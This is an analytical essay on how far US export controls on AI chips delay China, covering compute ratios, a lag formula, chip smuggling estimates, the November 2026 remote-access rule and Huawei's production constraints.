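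A shortage of chips seldom prevents a laboratory from training a flagship model, because it can give the job its best chips for a few months and make everyone else wait. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If the whole site trained one model for 90 days at 40 per cent of its rated speed, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. That is about 25 times the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* puts at 10^25. The site's total would be lower if Huawei's chips spent more time waiting for data from one another than this assumes.

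The shortage probably affects users first. Each new customer adds to the computing power a popular model needs, and serving customers depends heavily on memory because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it generates an answer. High-bandwidth memory is the component that limits Huawei most. Epoch AI infers that this is why Huawei gave one version of its Ascend 950 slower memory and designed it for processing the user's request, a stage that needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic.

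Older American chips have a similar weakness. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Chinese laboratory that bought Nvidia's H200 chips could match the performance of top American supercomputers, but at a premium of about 50 per cent for training and one to five times for serving users. Newer hardware is also improving faster at serving users than in raw speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

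Experiments are likely to suffer next, but less visibly, because outsiders don't know which methods a laboratory lacked the chips to try. If this order is right, a shortage shows up in adoption before test scores. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made the related argument that model benchmarks are the wrong measure and that the real American advantage is total compute, because it would drive economic transformation.

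### How large the American advantage is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. The estimated gap in ownership is wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the total and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, a ratio of about fourteen to one.

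The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Adding that many to the Chinese side lowers the ratio from fourteen to one to a little over eight to one. Counting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI does not treat as smuggling, would lower it further. A ratio of between six and eight to one is therefore a reasonable estimate for the stock of chips.

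New supply responds much more to policy. IFP calculated that in 2026 the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China if Washington banned all exports and nothing leaked. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips, the ratio would fall below four. With comparable sales by every American chip company, China could obtain slightly more than the United States. For individual chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that recent rule changes could cut the speed gap between controlled chips and freely exportable ones from 23.6 times to 3.54.

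These ratios mostly compare rated arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions against relying on that measure alone. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real American advantage somewhat larger than these ratios.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that the follower has an amount of effective compute C (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) and the leader has R times as much. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor g every year, it will be C × g^L after L years. It reaches the leader's present level when

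C × g^L = R × C

Dividing by C and taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

A reasonable starting value for g is 12, which assumes that hardware grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. The hardware figure matches growth at the best-supplied laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the compute in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold. EA Crux Project cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Combined with fourfold hardware growth, that gives a g of about 11, close to the starting value.

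| Leader's advantage R | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 months | 9.5 months |
| 5 | 7.8 months | 13.9 months |
| 6 | 8.7 months | 15.5 months |
| 7 | 9.4 months | 16.8 months |
| 12 | 12.0 months | 21.5 months |
| 17 | 13.7 months | 24.5 months |

Because the lag grows with the logarithm of R, doubling the leader's advantage always adds the same amount of time for a given g. When g is 12, it adds 3.3 months, whether the ratio goes from 3 to 6 or from 6 to 12, and when g is 4, it adds six months. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, with a doubling time of anywhere from five to fourteen months. If hardware grows fourfold a year, doubling the advantage therefore adds between 2.7 and 4.2 months.

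The lower growth rate may suit China better. OpenAI achieved fourfold growth in hardware, but the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 if smuggled chips made up a third of its total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to add 880,000 in 2026. With no other source of chips, China's hardware would grow by a factor of 1.44, and multiplying by 2.8 for efficiency gives a g of about 4. The column for 4 therefore describes a follower that depends on Huawei, while the column for 12 describes one that keeps pace with American expansion.

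Better algorithms shorten the lag even when both sides have them. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out, an improvement that helps everyone equally does not narrow a tenfold compute gap. But the follower then advances faster towards any fixed level of capability, so it needs less time to make up the same gap.

The formula gives the forward-looking lag. Replacing the follower's growth rate with the leader's gives the backward-looking lag. With a ratio of seven and a leader growing twelvefold a year, the backward-looking lag is 9.4 months, while the measured average in Epoch AI's index is seven months. A lag of seven months would correspond to a ratio of only about four. Copying or errors in any of the numbers could explain the difference.

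The same check is useful for forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028, arguing that "it all comes down to compute". If compute grows twelvefold a year, that lag implies an American compute advantage of only 1.9 to 3.5 times, well below the current ratio. In the scenario, China also steals algorithms and model weights, and this theft may explain more of the short lag than the argument about compute suggests.

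For the effect of denial we need the ratio that would exist without it. If this is R₀, the controls account for

ln(R / R₀) / ln(g)

years of lag. R₀ is almost certainly above one, because Chinese laboratories are also short of money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that the United States would have had three times as much compute as China under free trade, instead of seven. The controls would then explain about four months of lag with g at 12, or seven months with g at 4. Even the difference between IFP's ratios of 31 and four, if it lasted long enough to shape the whole stock of chips, would be worth only ten months at the faster rate and eighteen at the slower one.

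### Where the model breaks

No laboratory trains a model on a whole country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for all its work at the end of 2025. That was nearly as much as all of China had. If Beijing pooled the country's chips for one laboratory, that laboratory could match OpenAI's resources despite the national ratio of seven to one. If a dozen companies shared the chips equally, each would have about a tenth of what OpenAI had.

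Comparing single sites gives another estimate of the lag. Huawei's Horinger data centre has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That fourteenfold gap amounts to a lag of nearly thirteen months at twelvefold annual growth. National totals are a better guide to how many people and firms a country can serve than to who trains the best model.

A more serious problem is that the model treats g as fixed, while denial may lower it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the follower's only fourfold. A sixfold advantage becomes eighteenfold after one year, and the forward-looking lag rises from 15.5 months to 25, then keeps rising by about nine and a half months a year. If a cut-off slows the target's growth as well as halving its compute once, the delay therefore lengthens each year instead of staying fixed.

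This makes chip-making machines more important than the current stock of chips suggests. Feith argues that finished chips give China compute now, while machines let it make chips in the future. CNAS also expected anyone without access to better hardware to fall further behind over time. There is some evidence that growth has slowed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. Denial could also slow efficiency gains by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, though they could still use methods that American laboratories publish. If the leader fully automated research first, the difference in growth rates would widen further.

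The record so far does not fit the model closely. Epoch AI found that the share of world AI compute owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time. Under the model, China's lag should have grown, but by most accounts it has shrunk since 2022. Distillation, other copying, and smuggled and rented chips, which the ownership figures omit, may explain part of this. The formula is better for estimating how a change in the ratio affects the lag, other things being equal, than for predicting how far behind China will be.

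### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two policies by their effect on the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

Under the more permissive policy, a bargain with Beijing lets Chinese firms rent American computing through the large American cloud companies. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power peaks at seven in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five if China fails to expand its own chip production and to three if it succeeds. Under the strict policy, Washington enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. This raises the ratio in 2027 from six to twelve. After that, the ratio depends mostly on Chinese production, reaching 17 in 2030 if production expands slowly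 but dropping to five if it expands quickly.

If the American total is the same in both cases, the doubling in 2027 means that Chinese firms would otherwise get about half of their compute that year from rented, smuggled and licensed foreign chips. Rhodium Group considers closing off smuggling and unregulated renting a precondition of both policies, so even controlled access requires better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

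The formula converts the ratios for 2030 into the months of delay that the strict policy adds. If Chinese production expands slowly, the strict policy leaves a ratio of 17 instead of 5, which adds about six months if g is 12 and almost eleven if g is 4. If production expands quickly, the ratio is 5 instead of 3, which adds about two and a half months if g is 12 and four and a half if g is 4.

Those comparisons assume that China's chip industry does equally well under either policy. Opponents of tighter controls, among them Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argue that denial speeds up Chinese self-reliance. If they are right, and production expands quickly under strict enforcement but slowly under controlled access, both policies end at the same ratio in 2030, five to one. Feith rejects the argument because China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles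 without comparable American controls, and its drive for self-reliance in chips predates the current controls.

Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely end up somewhere between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either. Beijing would meanwhile continue to build its own chip industry.

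## Whether the controls keep chips and rented computing out

The second premise of the argument for denial, that the denying state can keep AI computing power from its rival, has held only partly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent more in other countries. Smuggling and renting defeat denial only if they provide enough computing power to cancel the delay it causes.

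Chinese companies have obtained restricted computing power, or something close to it, in four main ways. They have bought chips that Nvidia designed to fall just under a legal limit, stocked up before new rules took effect, bought chips diverted through third countries, and rented chips abroad.

### Chips designed to fall under the limit

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A800 and H800, the versions it made for China, did AI arithmetic as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but had slower links. BIS later found that they offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to The Republic of Agora (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for putting too much weight on link speed, which proved easy to get round, and for underestimating what a buyer could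 do with a very large number of weaker chips.

Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that in October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed as a test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and on TPP relative to the chip's area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, against 15,800 for the H100, but reads its memory faster. This made the H20 poor for training but good for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory. The US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025, then agreed to grant them that summer.

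Each gap between rules also gave buyers time to stock up. In August 2023, two months before BIS restricted the A800 and H800, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed orders worth $5 billion with Nvidia. A stockpile loses its value quickly, though. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a stockpile equal to one quarter's world sales would equal only 40 per cent of a quarter's sales a year later, and 16 per cent after two years.

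### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started when the legal alternatives disappeared. Gregory Allen told a House of Representatives committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. That year, journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, who showed them evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

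Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one of the first careful estimates of chip smuggling into China in a working paper for CNAS (2025). They put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Part of their evidence came from 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who gave a figure claimed an average stock of about 1,200 processors per listing for servers and 400 per listing for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Traders can advertise chips they don't have, or list the same chips twice, and the biggest deals may never appear on a public website.

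Epoch AI estimates that chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The low figure is based on diverted or missing chips identified in indictments and investigative reporting. The rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling, and any such allowance is partly guesswork. If the top figure were right, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

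Customs records offer a way to check for smuggling without catching smugglers. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would represent 64,000 chips. If those chips were H100s, they would be about a tenth of the median estimate for all routes.

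*No Red Flags*, a newsletter article of 4 December from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), gives a much larger figure, estimating that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. The same power would run fewer of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but they would do the work of about 1.6 million H100s. The estimate therefore falls in the upper part or at the top of Epoch AI's range, though it may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

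The public part of the evidence is again a mismatch in trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Most of that gap can be explained without smuggling. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so only China's figures count a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China as trade between the two. Many of the servers also contain only general-purpose chips, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues infer that a meaningful share of the servers hold AI chips, because those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for an ordinary server.

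The price is good evidence that AI chips are moving, but it does not distinguish smuggled servers from licensed ones. It also supports a smaller total than the headline figure. SemiAnalysis counts at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy 220,000 chips, which would draw between 0.3 and 0.5 gigawatts. The remaining gigawatt or more in the estimate has to come from earlier years, chips re-exported from the United States (which the firm believes is the largest source) and private data. SemiAnalysis sells those data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check them and the firm gains from a striking result. However, its customers would notice if its numbers were often wrong.

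A total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents fits all of this evidence. Any estimate above a million depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling or on data that only one firm can see.

### Megaspeed and the will to enforce

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power. American officials investigated whether it was supplying Chinese customers and whether some of its chips had gone to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion. At the server price used above, that would buy about 240,000 chips, so a single customer could change any national estimate. The number of chips that reached China is still not public.

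Officials had no trouble finding Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that a proposal to put the company on the Entity List stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted action. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after press reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive caused a scandal. Huang resigned over the reports, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing.

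More inspectors would not have solved that problem. They would help in other cases, because smugglers have also deceived inspectors who did visit, as Allen told Congress. But BIS relies on exporters to know their customers, and an exporter with billions of dollars at stake has reason not to investigate those customers closely and to object when officials do.

### Renting, and the rule of November 2026

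Chinese companies could rent access to restricted chips instead of smuggling them. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented A100s after it could no longer buy them, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for firms that cannot import chips.

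Nobody has a good public figure for how much computing power Chinese customers rent. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an upper limit, estimating that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent. That is more than four times all the AI computing power in China at the time. Chinese customers certainly used only part of it, but far more could have leaked through rentals than through smuggling.

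BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap by controlling the chips, without declaring that renting is an export. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

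A volume is significant if it totals more than 12,000,000 TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance their work as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid it by spreading one large cluster over several buildings. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later serves Chinese customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

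The second part of the rule concerns diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter reports the sale. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A B200, from the Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 and makes the limit about 330 chips. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so at most four racks fit under the limit.

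If 760 H100s trained one model for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. That is far fewer than OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and about a hundredth of what Huawei's Horinger data centre could perform in the same time. The limit therefore rules out training a frontier model on rented chips at one site without a licence.

The controls do less to stop a Chinese company from serving customers than from training models. Training requires thousands of chips to work on one job and constantly exchange results, but a company can serve different users from different places. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training home and run finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would ease the chip shortage in serving users, where it probably does the most harm, and free chips in China for training.

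The rule has other gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a website shows each visitor, and these run on the same kinds of chips as other AI. An operator has to find out what its customer is really running, and ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot find out unless it makes providers identify their customers. The rule covers chips that leave the United States, but Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre inside the US and use it from abroad. Chips that report their location would help against smuggling but would not reveal who is renting them.

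Other departments had just overruled BIS, which did not write this rule but has to review the licences. This may affect how well it enforces the rule. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before.

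### The first weeks, and the bills in Congress

The first effects were on the supply chain. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that Dell and Supermicro notified customers with existing orders. It was not clear whether the halt was temporary. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled.

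These are signs that sellers take the rule seriously, but they don't yet show that Chinese laboratories have less computing power, because existing services can continue until February and some buyers will look elsewhere.

Congress may go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself. That could cover chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the President's signature, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation in December. They also list the MATCH Act, which aims to align allied controls on chip-making machines with American ones. Both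 bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### Supercomputers in the 1990s

A limit fixed as a number becomes stricter as technology improves, as happened with earlier American controls on computer exports. In 1996 American firms needed a licence to sell civilian buyers in Russia or China a computer capable of more than 7 billion theoretical operations a second. For military buyers the limit was 2 billion. In 1997, after Russian nuclear-weapons laboratories had obtained American machines without licences, Congress ordered sellers to report sales above the lower limit and officials to check the computers after delivery.

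The limits did not last, because ordinary processors kept getting faster. By 1999 Apple was advertising a desktop computer as a supercomputer that the government restricted. Buyers could also link many cheap machines, each under the limit, into one powerful system. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit several times rather than license the sale of office computers. By early 2002 it stood at 190,000 million operations per second for all buyers in those countries, 27 times the limit for civilian buyers six years earlier.

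The same thing has begun to happen with AI chips. The October 2023 limit covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card. CNAS (2023) pointed out that a fixed limit covers more products every year, and that each additional controlled chip is another one that someone could divert. The November 2026 rule avoids the old mistake of ignoring linked machines, but its limit is also a fixed number. If chip speeds keep doubling every 1.4 years, a chip four years newer than the B200 will be about seven times faster, and fewer than 50 of them will add up to 12,000,000 TPP.

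Anyone could buy the parts for a 1990s cluster from many suppliers, but only a handful of firms still make the best AI chips and the memory they need. The United States can therefore keep a fixed export limit in place for longer than it could in the 1990s, if it is willing to accept the lost sales and the growing number of licences.

### How much leakage denial can bear

If the controls are meant to shut a rival out, they fail once enough chips leak to supply one good laboratory. By that standard they have already failed, because Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is comparable to all the chips the American laboratory xAI had at the time. Controls meant only to delay a rival can still work with much more smuggling, since the aim is to keep the rival's computing power small relative to the country's own.

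Suppose the leader has an amount of compute A, the target obtains D lawfully or from its own factories, and s leaks. The leader's advantage is

R = A / (D + s)

Without the leak it would be A / D. By the formula for the lag, the leak therefore shortens the delay by

ln(1 + s / D) / ln(g)

years, where g is the yearly growth in effective compute. If a third of China's two million or so H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were smuggled, D was about 1.3 million.

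| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | Delay lost if g = 12 | Delay lost if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 1.0 month | 1.7 months |
| 660,000 (median) | 2.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 1,600,000 (high) | 3.9 months | 7.0 months |

Smuggling has thus probably shortened China's delay by two to four months, which is a serious loss when the whole measured lag is about four to eight months, but not a total one. In the earlier example, the United States would have had three times as much compute as China under free trade, and has seven times as much now. For leakage to cancel the effect of the controls, China's total would have to rise from 2 million to 4.7 million, which would take 3.4 million leaked chips. That is twice Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling, but well within the 9 million chips that were available to rent. Because renting, unlike smuggling, could have defeated the controls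 by itself, the November rule is more important than another crackdown on smugglers.

The larger the lead Washington wants to keep, the less leakage it can tolerate. IFP's ratio of 31 to one for new compute in 2026 holds only if Washington bans all exports and no chips leak. Leakage must stay below 11 per cent of the American supply to keep that ratio above seven, and below 5 per cent to keep it above 12. Smuggled chips through 2025 equalled about 4 per cent of the American stock. At that rate, the ratio for new compute would fall from 31 to about 14, even without counting rented chips.

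Steady smuggling also limits how far the target country can fall behind. World chip supply is growing much faster than Huawei's output, so if smugglers keep taking the same share of world supply, smuggled chips will eventually make up most of China's supply. If leakage stays at 4 per cent of the American total, the ratio of American to Chinese compute could never rise much above 24, however badly China's own factories did. Denial would still delay China, but the lag would stop growing at about 15 months, assuming effective compute grows twelvefold each year.

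This tolerance does not extend to the machines that make chips, because a few of them can be enough. In 1983 and 1984 the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine delivered eight computer-guided milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, with control systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk. CoCom, the Western committee on export controls, banned such sales, but the exporters described the machines as simpler models. Western governments learned of the deal at the end of 1985 from an employee of a trading company involved in it. By then the shipyard could already use the machines to shape quieter submarine propellers. Congress punished Toshiba with import and procurement bans in 1988, but these could not reverse the transfer.

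The damage is disputed, since Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. But each machine kept producing for years, whereas a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power and soon falls behind newer chips. A government with few inspectors would do better to assign them to chip-making machines and the parts and servicing that keep those machines running.

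## Whether China can make its own chips

The third premise of the argument for denial is that the target cannot replace the withheld input, or do without it, in time. China is unlikely to replace American AI chips this decade. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. About two-thirds of Huawei's chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The supply of HBM limits Huawei's output most today, but from about 2028 the low speed of each chip will probably matter more.

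### The production chain, step by step

Chinese firms have little trouble designing AI chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 of them. But the factories available to these firms limit what they can design. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that Huawei got more than 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of only about 400 each, probably because Huawei now relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, where too many large dies would come out defective.

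China is furthest behind in lithography. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines. This takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense until 2030, and Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines to arrive only after that. CSIS reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have built a prototype of such a machine, partly from components of old ASML tools. Even a working prototype is usually many years from use in volume production. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with the technology only around 2019.

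Fabrication yield is the share of dies that work. A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. If defects occur at random with an average density D, the yield Y for dies of area A is

Y = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies. Huawei would get about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer by moving to the smaller size. SMIC keeps its actual yields secret. An Asia Society essay estimates that they are about a third of TSMC's for comparable chips, and that the cost is 40 to 50 per cent higher. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend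 chip, against about three at TSMC. The slow cycle also delays improvement, because engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has worked.

Poor yields are expensive, but SMIC can probably still make enough dies. Patel and colleagues put its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculated that a single-digit percentage of this would produce more than a million of Huawei's Ascend dies. Huawei has to share that capacity with makers of phone chips and with rivals such as Cambricon, which aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

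Memory now limits output. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only a couple of years behind the leaders in ordinary memory but has barely started on HBM. Chinese firms relied on a stockpile in 2025. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates. In all, China obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

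By November 2026, China was clearly short of HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, which will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix parts. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of a recent type of HBM cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the entire chip. Huawei can design memory well enough, but it lacks a factory that can make it by the million. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a design with twice the data-pin density of the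 Korean chips now in mass production. Patel and colleagues point out that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, not those on lithography or TSMC.

China is strong in packaging, which joins processor and memory into one device. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work there for decades, and export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies together. Huawei hopes to make up for its weakness in lithography by stacking processor dies vertically, which it calls LogicFolding. It has begun with phone chips, because they are small and run cool. In Epoch AI's example, where both dies in a stack have to work and engineers cannot test them first, half the stacks of 137-square-millimetre dies would be good, but only about 12 per cent of stacks of 400-square-millimetre dies would be. Huawei does not plan a stacked version of its Ascend AI chip until 2030,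 while Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies in 2028.

How much of a chip's rated speed users get depends on its software. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which the most demanding AI laboratories have helped correct for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Running finished models is easier. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that a widely used open-source program now supports DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Ascend systems. The shortage of Nvidia chips helps Huawei improve its software, because laboratories that have to use Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can then fix.

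### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR uses slower memory that China can make in quantity, and the 950DT uses HBM. The table compares them with Nvidia's B300, using Epoch AI's figures. Speeds are in thousands of trillions of operations a second. Low-precision numbers, which use four or eight bits, are faster to process but less exact. The B300's eight-bit speed is calculated from a ratio in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

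| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | Not estimated | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 750,000 | 320,000 | – |

Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's 2022 H100 when computing with eight-bit numbers. On paper, it is also slower than Huawei's earlier 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire reads this as a sign that SMIC is struggling and that TSMC made most or all of the earlier dies. Under Huawei's roadmap, the Ascend 970 would come close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared.

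The 950DT compares better with the B300 on value for money than on speed, at least for some work. The two chips provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth matters most for serving users. Arithmetic matters more in training, and the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much of it per dollar.

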